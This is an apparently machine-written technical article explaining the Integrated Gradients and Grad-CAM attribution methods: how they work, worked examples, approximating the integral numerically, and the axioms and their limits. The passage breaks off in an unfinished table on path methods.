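# Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM: attribution methods meant to work on any deep network

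## What does an attribution map claim about a network?

Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM (short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping) are two methods for explaining single predictions of a neural network. Each takes a trained network, one input and one of the network's outputs, and produces an attribution map, which gives each input feature or image region a number for how much it contributed to that output. For images, the usual display is a heatmap over the picture. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan of Google introduced Integrated Gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), and Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues at Virginia Tech and Georgia Tech introduced Grad-CAM in *Grad-CAM* (2016). Both methods use gradients, which every standard toolkit for training networks computes, and researchers now apply them well beyond the networks they were first tried on.

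### The score and its gradient

Once trained, a network has fixed weights and is a function from numbers to numbers. For example, ImageNet is a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. An ImageNet classifier takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers at three per pixel, and returns 1,000 scores, one for each class. Selvaraju and colleagues used a photograph of a dog and a cat, with "boxer" and "tiger cat" as the classes of interest.

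An attribution map explains one number, the target score, which someone has to choose. A heatmap is therefore incomplete unless it names the class whose score it explains. For this photograph, the Grad-CAM map for "tiger cat" covers the cat and the map for "boxer" covers the dog. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) gives a subtler example. In one picture of a domed building, the map for "dome" highlights the round upper part and the map for "palace" highlights the flat lower part.

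There is a second choice to make. Most classifiers end with a softmax, which converts the raw class scores $S_c$, known as logits, into probabilities that sum to one:

$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_j e^{S_j}}$$

The target score can be the logit or the probability, which also depends on the logits of the other classes. If there are only two classes, with a logit of 4 for the cat and 3 for the dog, the cat's probability is 0.73. If a change in the image lowers the dog's logit to 1, the cat's probability rises to 0.95, although its own logit has not changed. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used logits for this reason. Selvaraju and colleagues also use the logit, while Sundararajan and colleagues define their method for a function with values between 0 and 1, which fits a probability. Either choice is legitimate, but a map for the probability also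 gives credit to anything in the image that lowers the other classes' logits.

The gradient of the target score contains one slope for each input number, which measures how fast the score changes when that number changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Backpropagation, which is also used to train the network, computes all 150,528 slopes in one backward pass. Simonyan and colleagues turned the slopes into an image called a saliency map by taking the absolute value of each slope and keeping the largest of the three colour values at each pixel. They justified this by arguing that the network behaves almost like a linear function close to a given image, with the gradient as its weights.

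A slope is a sensitivity, however, and a contribution is something else. Consider the score $3x_1 + 0.1x_2$ at the input $x_1 = 0$, $x_2 = 50$. The first feature has by far the larger slope, yet the whole score of 5 comes from the second. To speak of a contribution at all, one needs a point of comparison, and here it was tacitly zero. Sundararajan and colleagues build this into their definition of the attribution problem. Given a function $F$, an input $x$ and a baseline $x'$ that stands for absent information (a black image, say), an attribution is a vector

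$$A_F(x, x') = (a_1, \ldots, a_n)$$

in which $a_i$ is the contribution of feature $x_i$ to the prediction $F(x)$.

In a linear function, each feature contributes its weight times its change from the baseline. In a deep network, the slopes change between baseline and input, so there are many defensible ways to divide the total change in output among the features. Integrated Gradients averages the slopes along the straight line between the two points. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) traces the differences between methods to a few choices, including the baseline, the path and the kind of perturbation. It concludes that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method", which seems right, and it means that two maps of the same prediction can disagree without either containing an error.

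Grad-CAM has no explicit baseline. It works from activations inside the network, so it depends on how the network is built.

### Inside a convolutional network and a vision transformer

Each layer of a convolutional network slides small filters across the previous layer's output. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of activations that are high wherever the filter's pattern occurs. Positions in the grid match positions in the image, so the top left of a feature map corresponds to the top left of the photograph. Deeper layers respond to more complex patterns and usually have coarser grids. Zhou and colleagues give grid sizes of 7 by 7 for the last layer of the classifier GoogLeNet and 14 by 14 for their modified version of VGGnet, another classifier. For an image 224 pixels on each side, one cell of a 7 by 7 grid corresponds to a block of 32 by 32 pixels, though its activation depends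 on a wider area.

In networks of GoogLeNet's type, two simple steps lead from the last feature maps to the logits. Global average pooling replaces each feature map $A^k$ by its mean $\bar{A}^k$, and a final linear layer weights the means:

$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c \, \bar{A}^k$$

where $w_k^c$ is the weight of feature map $k$ for class $c$ (leaving out a constant). Averaging discards position. Some older networks, such as the original VGG, have fully connected layers at this point, which mix all positions together. In both designs the last convolutional layer is the last place where the network still has a layout of the image, and that is where Selvaraju and colleagues apply Grad-CAM.

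*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which cuts a 224 by 224 image into a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches, each 16 by 16 pixels. A learned linear map turns each patch into a vector called a patch token, which has 768 entries in ViT-Base. The network adds a learned position vector to each token and puts one extra token, [CLS], at the front of the sequence, for a total of 197 tokens.

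The tokens then pass through 12 blocks, each with an attention step and a small feed-forward network. Attention moves information between tokens. It computes a query, a key and a value for every token, then compares each token's query with every token's key. A softmax turns these comparisons into weights, which determine how much of each token's value goes to the token that made the query. The weights form a 197-by-197 attention matrix whose rows each sum to one. Each block of ViT-Base has 12 attention heads, and each head produces its own matrix, so a single image produces 144 matrices.

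Residual connections and layer normalisation also matter for attribution. Each step adds its result to the tokens it received, so every token carries a running sum through the network, called the residual stream. Before each step, layer normalisation rescales every token by its own mean and variance, then applies a learned scale and offset. At the end, a classification head computes the class scores from the [CLS] token alone.

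The patch tokens still have an order, so they can be put back into a 14 by 14 grid, but the network makes little use of that grid. Dosovitskiy and colleagues note that they use the image's two-dimensional structure only when they cut it into patches and when they adjust the position vectors to a new image size, so the network has to learn all other spatial relations from data. Attention is global from the first block, so a token deep in the network may carry information from anywhere in the image.

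### Three kinds of access

Some attribution methods need none of this machinery. Occlusion covers part of the image with a grey square, runs the network again and records the drop in the target score. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, replaced the single square with many random masks. Their method draws a small random grid of zeros and ones, enlarges it smoothly to the size of the image, shifts it by a random amount and multiplies it into the picture. The importance of a pixel $\lambda$ is the average score over the masks $M$ that leave it visible:

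$$S(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, f(I \odot M) \mid M(\lambda) = 1 \,\right]$$

Here $I$ is the image, $f$ is the network's score and $\odot$ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. In one of their examples, a classifier detected a cow in a photograph of sheep, and the map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep. Such methods work on any model that accepts an image and returns a number, including one available only through a paid interface. They need one run of the network per mask, typically thousands for one map, and the masked images are unlike any in the training data.

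Integrated Gradients needs the gradient of the whole function from input to score. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 gradient computations are usually enough. The user doesn't need to know what the layers are, as long as the function is differentiable almost everywhere. They used the same procedure on two image classifiers, a question classifier, a translation system and a network that screens molecules. With text, the score can't be differentiated with respect to a word itself, so the gradient has to stop at the word's embedding, the vector that represents it in the network's first layer, and the user must decide to treat that embedding as the input.

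Grad-CAM needs gradients at a chosen internal layer. It weights each feature map by the average gradient of the target score with respect to that map, adds the weighted maps together and keeps only the positive values. This calculation can be done at many layers, but it produces a picture only if the layer has positions that correspond to places in the image. A fully connected layer has no such positions. Selvaraju and colleagues claimed only that Grad-CAM applies to any network based on convolutions, including systems that caption images or answer questions about them.

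### How far "architecture-agnostic" goes

An attribution method is architecture-agnostic if it applies to different kinds of network without new rules for each kind of layer. It is architecture-specific if it relies on components that only some networks have, or on rules written for particular layers. *DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola et al., 2026) classifies both Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM as architecture-agnostic. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana et al., 2026) calls them "largely architecture-agnostic", since using Grad-CAM on a vision transformer requires reshaping tokens into a grid.

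Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, describe six places in a single transformer block from which one might take the "feature maps", including the normalised tokens, the attention matrix and the output of the feed-forward network. Each gives the heatmap a different mathematical meaning, so stating only that Grad-CAM was used on a vision transformer does not identify the procedure. They examined 175 papers that apply Grad-CAM or a close relative to these networks and found that most do not fully specify what they did.

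Architecture-specific methods can also work on fewer networks than their reputation suggests. Nishankar and colleagues tried 13 methods on eight networks, seven of them transformers or hybrids. Attention rollout multiplies attention matrices across layers, and AttnLRP sends the score backwards using rules written for attention. Both were available for only one of the seven, the original vision transformer of Dosovitskiy and colleagues. The other six have no [CLS] token for rollout to start from, and the published AttnLRP software has no rules for their forms of attention.

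Attribution methods differ in what they require of a network. RISE requires the least, Integrated Gradients needs the network to be differentiable, Grad-CAM also needs a spatial layer, and rollout needs one particular design. A method that runs on a network can still produce a poor map. Wróbel and colleagues warn that general-purpose methods are prone to artefacts on transformers, caused by the patches and by attention.

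### What follows from a bright region

Suppose the map for "tiger cat" is bright over the cat's striped flank. Strictly, this shows only how the method divides credit for the "tiger cat" score on that photograph, and it does not extend to other photographs of cats.

An attribution map also leaves out how the network combined its evidence. Sundararajan and colleagues say that their method does not address interactions between features or "the logic employed by the network". For example, the function $x_1 x_2$ requires both features, while $(x_1 + x_2)/2$ averages them. With a baseline of zero and an input of $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, Integrated Gradients assigns one half to each feature in both cases.

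When Petsiuk and colleagues write about the cause of a model's decision, they mean that removing certain pixels changes the output. In their example, a classifier recognises a car partly by the road beneath it. A map that highlights the road may be correct about the classifier, but it doesn't imply that roads cause cars to be present. Sarpong and Commey argue more generally that attributions can be read as causal claims about the world only under assumptions about how the data arose, which authors rarely state.

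It is more contested whether an attribution map shows what a network has learned. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this with classifiers for cats and dogs. One group of classifiers trained on photographs with a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, a second on photographs with the watermark on half of each, and a third on photographs without it. The first group learned to use the watermark. Its performance, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer went with dogs. But five attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients, highlighted the watermark in all three groups. The watermark's presence in the test image explained more than 45% of the variation in the importance of that area, while its role in training explained at most 3%.

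This is strong evidence against treating a highlighted watermark as proof of a learned shortcut. It is weaker evidence that the maps misrepresented what affected the scores. Classifiers trained without watermarks did somewhat worse on photographs that contained one, so the watermark probably did affect their scores. Clark and colleagues also took absolute values of the attributions, which merges evidence for a class with evidence against it, and they did not test Grad-CAM.

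Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a related result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. For reasonably flexible classes of model, a family of methods that includes Integrated Gradients can do no better than random guessing at tasks such as spotting a spurious feature. They recommend first stating the question concretely. Running the model repeatedly on altered inputs can then outperform many more complex attribution methods. Clark and colleagues used a check of this kind to show that the first group relied on the watermark, with photographs in which the watermark no longer predicted the animal.

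## How are Integrated Gradients computed?

Integrated Gradients averages the slope of the network's score with respect to each feature between the baseline and the input, then multiplies that average by the change in the feature's value. The slope at the input alone can miss a contribution completely, because the score often stops responding to a feature once enough of it is present, an effect called saturation.

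### Saturation

Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a network that has one input:

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

ReLU, a standard step in image networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Consider the function $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$. Its output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. Between a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the output rises by 1, and $x$ is the only feature, so its attribution should be 1. But the gradient at $x = 2$ is 0, so the gradient multiplied by the input is also 0.

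The same thing happens in full-sized classifiers. A tutorial from TensorFlow, Google's software library for neural networks, brightens a photograph of a fireboat in steps from black to normal and feeds each version to Inception V1, also called GoogLeNet. The predicted probability of "fireboat" rises early, then flattens over roughly the last 40% of the brightening and ends at about 0.4. Gradients taken at the original photograph come from this flat stretch, so they give little information about which pixels produced the rise.

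A probability can also saturate because of the softmax. Its slope with respect to its own logit is $P_c(1 - P_c)$, which is 0.25 when the probability is 0.5 and about 0.01 when it is 0.99. Using the logit as the target score removes this saturation, but not the flat regions inside the network.

### The integral

For feature $i$, the attribution is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

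The number $\alpha$ marks a position on the straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$. The network receives the baseline at $\alpha = 0$ and the input at $\alpha = 1$. If the input is a photograph and the baseline is a black image, the point at $\alpha = 0.3$ is the photograph at 30% of its brightness. All features change together, so the network never receives a picture in which only one pixel has changed.

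The partial derivative is the slope for feature $i$ at a point on this line. Because $\alpha$ runs over an interval of length one, the integral is the average of this slope along the line.

The factor $(x_i - x_i')$ is the total change in feature $i$ along the path. It comes from a change of variables. When $\alpha$ increases by a small amount $d\alpha$, feature $i$ changes by $(x_i - x_i')\,d\alpha$, and multiplying this change by the slope gives the effect on the score. The factor therefore converts an average sensitivity, in units of score per unit of brightness, into units of score.

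For the saturated network, the slope is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. The average slope is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so the attribution is 0.5 × 2 = 1, which equals the whole rise in the output.

### Why the attributions add up

Completeness means that the attributions sum to $F(x) - F(x')$. To derive it, follow the score along the line and call it $g(\alpha) = F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))$, an ordinary function of one variable. By the chain rule, its slope is

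$$g'(\alpha) = \sum_i \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,(x_i - x_i')$$

If we integrate both sides from 0 to 1, the right side becomes the sum of all the attributions. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the left side becomes $g(1) - g(0)$, which is $F(x) - F(x')$.

Sundararajan and colleagues state completeness for functions that are continuous everywhere and have discontinuous slopes only on a set of measure zero. Networks built from ReLUs, sigmoids and pooling meet this condition. Strictly, the line from baseline to input must also cross the kinks, where the slope is discontinuous, instead of running along one. Other paths between the same two points also give complete attributions, so completeness alone does not explain the choice of a straight line.

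Completeness means that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's score at the input and its score at the baseline. If those scores are 0.9 and 0.3, the attributions add up to 0.6. A user can read them as shares of the prediction itself only when the baseline's score is close to zero, which is one reason Sundararajan and colleagues recommend such a baseline.

Each attribution is also a net figure, so it can be small even when it combines large positive and negative effects. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (Liu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2026) extends the chain rule through every layer, expressing a pixel's attribution as a sum over all the routes from that pixel through the network's units to the output. In a classifier of handwritten digits, one unit was active on images of the digit 3 but contributed little to the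 score for "3", because strong positive and negative contributions among its 16,384 routes to the score nearly cancelled.

### An example by hand

Let $F(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2^2$, with the input $(1, 2)$ and the baseline $(0, 0)$. The score is 4 at the input and 0 at the baseline, so the attributions have to sum to 4.

A point on the line has the coordinates $(\alpha, 2\alpha)$. The slope with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2^2$, which equals $4\alpha^2$ there. The slope with respect to $x_2$ is $2 x_1 x_2$, which also equals $4\alpha^2$. The average of $4\alpha^2$ between 0 and 1 is $4/3$. Multiplying by the distances gives

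$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = 1 \times \tfrac{4}{3} = \tfrac{4}{3}, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_2 = 2 \times \tfrac{4}{3} = \tfrac{8}{3}$$

and the two add up to 4.

Gradient times input uses the slopes at the end of the line, which are both 4, and gives 4 and 8. These sum to 12, three times the score. The proportions are still right in this case because both slopes grow in the same way along the line. In the saturated network, the slope at the end is zero, so gradient times input gives zero.

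### Approximating the integral

For a real network nobody can do this integral on paper, so software replaces it with an average over a finite number of points. The formula in the 2017 paper divides the line into $m$ equal steps and takes the gradient at the end of each one:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x_i') \times \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

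With four steps in the example above, the gradients come from $\alpha = 0.25$, $0.5$, $0.75$ and $1$. The average slope comes out as 1.875 instead of 1.333, because the slope keeps rising and every step uses its highest value. The total is 5.625, which is 1.625 too much. Other rules do far better with about the same work:

| Rule | Gradients taken at $\alpha$ = | Attribution of $x_1$ | Attribution of $x_2$ | Total | Gap from 4 |
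|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right endpoint, four steps | 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 1.875 | 3.75 | 5.625 | 1.625 |
| Trapezoid, four steps | 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 1.375 | 2.75 | 4.125 | 0.125 |
| Midpoint, four steps | 0.125, 0.375, 0.625, 0.875 | 1.3125 | 2.625 | 3.9375 | −0.0625 |
| Gauss–Legendre, two points | 0.211, 0.789 | 1.333 | 2.667 | 4 | 0 |

The trapezoid rule gives the first and last gradients half weight. The midpoint rule computes the gradient at the middle of each step, so overestimates and underestimates within the step largely cancel.

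Adding steps shrinks the gap faster with midpoints than with right endpoints. In this example, the right-endpoint total is $4 + 6/m + 2/m^2$ and the midpoint total is $4 - 1/m^2$. The right-endpoint total needs 31 steps to come within 5% of the correct value, while the midpoint total is within 2% at four steps. The pattern holds for smooth functions generally. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026), a study of language models that uses a variant of the method, switched from endpoints to midpoints because the error then falls with the square of the number of steps, with no extra computation. *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) keeps the endpoint sum but chooses where to put the points. Its error bound grows with how fast the gradient changes and with the square of the spacing, so it helps to put the points closer together where the gradient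 changes quickly.

Gauss–Legendre quadrature chooses both the positions and the weights of $m$ points so that they integrate any polynomial of degree up to $2m - 1$ without error. The slope in the example has degree two, so two points are enough. Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs*, used this fact to design a network for graph data. They replaced its ReLUs with quadratic functions, which makes every logit a polynomial of known degree. For their network with four blocks, eight points removed all error except rounding. This approach limits the choice of network, because the guarantee does not cover ReLUs, softmax probabilities or attention.

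### How far to trust the check

Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to check the gap between the sum of the attributions and $F(x) - F(x')$, which takes almost no computation, and to add steps until the gap is small. They find that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough to approximate the integral within 5%. Their translation system needed 100 to 1,000 steps, which they explain by saying that it is highly nonlinear.

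A large gap proves that the approximation is poor, but a small gap is weaker evidence that it is accurate, because errors in different attributions can cancel. For example, if $F = x_1^2 - x_2^2$, the input is $(1, 1)$ and the baseline is zero, the correct attributions are 1 and −1. The right-endpoint rule with four steps gives 1.25 and −1.25. These still sum to $F(1, 1) - F(0, 0) = 0$, so the gap is zero even though both attributions are 25% too large in magnitude.

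Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, measured the error from approximating the integral with a finite number of steps. Along a straight line, the score of a ReLU network is made up of straight pieces, and the gradient is constant within each piece. They could therefore compute the integral exactly by finding where each piece ends, taking one gradient per piece and weighting it by the piece's length. They compared the exact and approximate attributions on three networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Even with enough steps for the attributions to add up to roughly the difference in score between the input and the baseline, the mean relative error was 25%, 24% and 45%.

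Getting within 5% of the exact attributions took far more points, on average 137 to 269 with left endpoints and 92 to 223 with the trapezoid rule. These averages exclude images that needed more than 1,000 points. On some images the trapezoid rule did worse than the endpoint rules, which can happen when the gradient jumps from piece to piece. Sotoudeh and Thakur also found cases where five points happened to give an accurate result but four or six gave a bad one.

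These networks were small, so the percentages may not carry over to larger ones. Still, the result is a good reason not to rely on the sum check alone. It is safer to also double the number of points and see whether the individual attributions change.

### The procedure and its cost

In practice the computation has six steps.

1. Choose the target score and the baseline, and record the score at both the input and the baseline.
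2. Create the interpolated inputs $x' + \alpha(x - x')$ for the chosen values of $\alpha$.
3. Run them through the network in batches and compute the gradient of the target score with respect to each one.
4. Average the gradients, with the weights that the integration rule prescribes.
5. Multiply the average, feature by feature, by $x - x'$.
6. Compare the sum of the attributions with the difference between the two recorded scores, and return to step 2 with more points if the gap is too large.

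The target has to stay the same throughout, because attributions for the logit will not sum to a difference in probabilities, however many points the user takes along the path.

Software packages approximate the integral differently. Captum's *Integrated Gradients*, for PyTorch, uses 50 Gauss–Legendre points by default and offers left, right, midpoint and trapezoid sums as alternatives. On request, it also returns the gap between the sum of the attributions and the change in score, called the "convergence delta". The delta is in units of the score, so 0.01 is negligible if the score rose by 0.9 but serious if it rose by 0.02. Xplique's *Integrated Gradients* uses the trapezoid rule, as does the TensorFlow tutorial, which sets 50 steps by default but uses 240 for the fireboat. Sotoudeh and Thakur's measurements suggest that 50 points would often be too few for their networks, though they did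 not test Gauss–Legendre.

Each point requires one forward and one backward pass, so a map with $m$ points takes about $m$ times as much computation as a plain gradient. The number of features hardly matters, since one backward pass computes the gradients for all of them. Batching helps a graphics processor process the points faster, and smaller batches save memory, but neither changes the number of gradients. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026), on forecasting at banks, gives the same estimate and states that the computation does not grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

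For one image and 50 points, this takes little compute, but the amount grows with the number of inputs and baselines. *XU-RS* (2026), which applies the method to a language model's uncertainty, compares a prompt with 128 baselines. It used 512 points for 123 of them and 2,048 for the other five, which required 73,216 gradients in total, not counting earlier runs and checks.

### From numbers to a picture

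For a colour image, Integrated Gradients produces three signed numbers per pixel, one for each colour channel. A heatmap shows only one number per pixel, and the three can be reduced to one in several ways.

Adding a pixel's three color-channel attributions with their signs preserves completeness, because the pixel totals still sum to the change in score. But a pixel with +0.3 in red and −0.3 in green looks irrelevant. The TensorFlow tutorial adds absolute values instead, which gives that pixel 0.6 and makes it one of the brightest. The resulting picture shows how strongly each pixel mattered, but not whether it raised or lowered the score.

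Attributions can also lose their sign outside image tasks. In *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models*, Šarčević and Frid (2026) explained a classifier that detects depression from brain-wave recordings. They ranked 19 electrodes by their absolute attributions, averaged over time and subjects, so an electrode that pushes the score up receives the same rank as one that pushes it down by the same amount.

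Clipping the brightness scale also changes how an attribution map looks. Suppose one pixel has an attribution of 0.2 and most of the others have 0.002. On a scale from 0 to 0.2, those others appear at 1% of full brightness, and the map looks like a single dot on black. If the user caps the scale at 0.004, they appear at 50%, and the map seems to cover the whole object. The attributions are the same in both pictures, so a caption should state the cap and how the colour channels were combined.

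### What the method was first used for

To display the attributions for GoogLeNet, Sundararajan and colleagues (2017) summed them over the colour channels and scaled the photograph's pixels by the result. They judged that these pictures showed an object's distinctive features better than gradient times image did, but they based this on comparing selected examples by eye.

The second image network in "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. The paper shows positive attributions in green and negative ones in red over a grey version of the photograph. The attributions are concentrated on a few spots that appear to be lesions, and are positive around the edge of each lesion and negative inside it. The paper concludes that the network focuses on the boundaries of the lesions. Taking absolute values would have hidden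 this pattern.

In the question classifier, which predicts what type of answer a question calls for, the attributions mostly matched familiar rules, such as "how many" indicating a number. They also revealed a bad rule, in which the name "charles" counted as a sign of a yes-or-no question. For the translation system, the attributions linked the German "und" mainly to "and", and "morgen" mainly to "morning".

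The chemistry network predicts whether a molecule is active against a given biological target. By completeness, the attributions add up to the difference between the molecule's score and the baseline's, so the score can be divided among groups of features. For one molecule, bonded pairs of atoms contributed 46% of the score and all other pairs −3%. If the baseline's score is close to zero, the individual atoms contributed the remaining 57%.

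The most convincing case came from a related chemistry network, where several atoms in one molecule received identical attributions although they were bonded to different neighbours. Sundararajan and colleagues examined the architecture and found that it did not fully combine the features of atoms with those of atom pairs, so any two atoms of the same type with the same number of each kind of bond contributed identically. The attributions thus led them to a fault they could confirm in the network's design, which the heatmap readings did not.

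## Which axioms do Integrated Gradients satisfy, and are they unique?

Attribution methods are hard to test because nobody knows the correct attributions for a real network. One test removes the pixels with the highest attributions and measures how far the score falls, but the score may fall only because the altered image is unlike anything in the training data. Another checks whether the attribution lies inside a box drawn around the object, but a network may have good reason to use the background. Sundararajan and colleagues found no experiment that could show whether a bad result came from the attribution method, the network, or an unnatural test image. They instead started from axioms, which are properties that any attribution method should have, and concluded that Integrated Gradients is the only method of its type that satisfies them all.

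Integrated Gradients satisfies the axioms proposed in "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks", except in some cases where the network is not differentiable. The paper's claim that Integrated Gradients is the only such method is false as stated, but later papers have proved versions of the claim that add further axioms.

### The axioms

| Axiom | Requirement | A case that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
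| Sensitivity (a) | If the input differs from the baseline in one feature only, and the scores differ, that feature has a non-zero attribution. | The plain gradient of $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ is 0 at $x = 2$, although the score has risen by 1. |
| Sensitivity (b), or dummy | A feature that the function does not depend on has an attribution of zero. | Dividing the change in score equally among all features gives unused features a share. |
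| Implementation invariance | Two networks with the same output for every input receive the same attributions. | DeepLIFT, on the two networks described below. |
| Linearity | The attributions for $aF + bG$ are $a$ times those for $F$ plus $b$ times those for $G$. | With absolute values, $x$ and $-x$ each give an attribution of 1 at $x = 1$, but their sum is the zero function. |
| Completeness | The attributions add up to $F(x) - F(x')$. | Gradient times input gives a total of 12 for $x_1 x_2^2$ at $(1, 2)$, where the score is 4. |
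| Symmetry preservation | If swapping two features never changes the function, and they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, their attributions are equal. | Raising $x_1$ before $x_2$ in $x_1 x_2$, from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$, gives 0 and 1. |

Most of these axioms are easy to verify for Integrated Gradients. It uses only the slopes of the function, which are the same however the network is built. Slopes and integrals are both linear, so the attributions are too. An unused feature has a slope of zero, so it gets zero attribution. Completeness follows from the derivation in the previous section. If two symmetric features start equal and end equal, they stay equal along the straight line, so they have the same slopes and get the same attributions.

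Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) point out in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* that completeness does not imply sensitivity (a) for every method, although Sundararajan and colleagues describe it as a stronger form of that axiom. Suppose only $x_1$ changes and a method attributes the whole change in score to $x_2$. The attributions add up to the change in score, but $x_1$ gets zero. Integrated Gradients avoids this because the factor $x_i - x_i'$ is zero for every unchanged feature, so the changed feature gets the full amount.

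### Two networks with the same function

DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) both send the score backwards through the network, layer by layer, using their own rules in place of the gradient. They were designed partly to deal with saturation. Sundararajan and colleagues show that they break implementation invariance, with two small networks:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big), \qquad g = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

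The inner parts differ only when $x_1$ is below 1, where both networks output 0, so the networks compute the same function. Both output 1 at the input $(3, 1)$ and 0 at the baseline $(0, 0)$.

On the straight line $(3t, t)$, the output is $\mathrm{ReLU}(2t - 1)$, which is zero for the first half and then rises. In the second half, the slopes are 1 for $x_1$ and −1 for $x_2$, so they average 0.5 and −0.5 over the whole line. Multiplying these averages by the input changes, 3 and 1, gives attributions of 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks.

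DeepLIFT's basic rule gives each unit a single slope, the change in its output from the baseline divided by the change in its input, and multiplies these slopes backwards. In $f$, the last ReLU's input goes from −1 to 1 and its output from 0 to 1, so its slope is one half. This halves the two features' contributions, from 3 and −1 to 1.5 and −0.5. In $g$, the last ReLU's input and output both go from 0 to 1, so its slope is 1. The flat part is now in the branch for $x_1$, where the output rises by 2 while $x_1$ rises by 3, a slope of two thirds. This scales down only the contribution of $x_1$, so the attributions are 2 and −1.

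LRP divides each unit's share of the score among its inputs in proportion to what they added. The result depends on how it treats the constant −1:

| Method | Attributions for $f$ | Attributions for $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) |
| DeepLIFT, basic rule | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |
| LRP, constant receives no share | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |
| LRP, constant receives a share | (3, −1) | (3, −1) |

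In the last row, the two networks happen to agree, but the input attributions add up to 2 instead of 1 because the constant is assigned −1.

Two older methods, deconvolution and guided backpropagation, also break sensitivity (a) on the same networks. For a fixed $x_1$ above 1, the output falls steadily as $x_2$ rises from 0 to $x_1 - 1$, but both methods give $x_2$ an attribution of zero for every input. This is because they discard negative signals at each ReLU on the backward pass, and the signal reaching $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ is always negative.

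Sundararajan and colleagues defend implementation invariance by noting that a network often has more parameters than its function requires, so two training runs could produce different weights but the same function. They consider it undesirable for the explanations to differ in that case. This argument is persuasive if the explanation is meant to describe the function, but less so for someone who wants to know how a particular network computes its answer. Methods that read internal layers, such as Grad-CAM, are not designed to satisfy implementation invariance.

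### A gap at the kinks

In *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, Lerma and Lucas (2021) found that the conditions given in 2017 are too weak to guarantee completeness. A function can be continuous and have a slope almost everywhere without being the integral of that slope. Cantor's staircase, for example, climbs from 0 to 1 although its slope is zero almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas prove completeness under stronger conditions. The function must be Lipschitz, meaning its output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in input, and it must have a gradient at almost every point of the path.

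Standard ReLU networks meet the first condition, but the second can fail. For example, the straight path from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$ for $\max(x_1, x_2)$ lies entirely on the kink where $x_1 = x_2$. The partial derivatives do not exist there, so the attributions are undefined. Software still returns numbers, but they depend on how the network computes the maximum. One network can compute it as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + x_2$ and another as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1) + x_1$. With the usual convention that the slope of a ReLU at zero is zero, the first gives $x_1$ and $x_2$ attributions of 0 and 1, and the second gives them 1 and 0. Both networks compute the same symmetric function, so implementation invariance and symmetry preservation both fail. Exact ties along a whole line should be rare in most data, but they can arise in image networks when a layer takes the maximum over a uniform patch.

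### Paths and cost sharing

Integrated Gradients belongs to a family called path methods, which follow some route from the baseline to the input. If $\gamma(t)$ is the position at time $t$, with $\gamma(0) = x'$ and $\gamma(1) = x$, the attribution of feature $i$ is

$$\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(\gamma(t)\big)\, \frac{d\gamma_i}{dt}\, dt$$

This is the slope for feature $i$, weighted by how fast that feature is moving at each moment. A path is monotone if no feature ever turns back on its way from its baseline value to its input value. The choice of path matters a great deal, as the function $x_1 x_2^2$ from the previous section shows:

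| Route from (0, 0) to (1, 2) | Attribution of $x_1$ | Attribution of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
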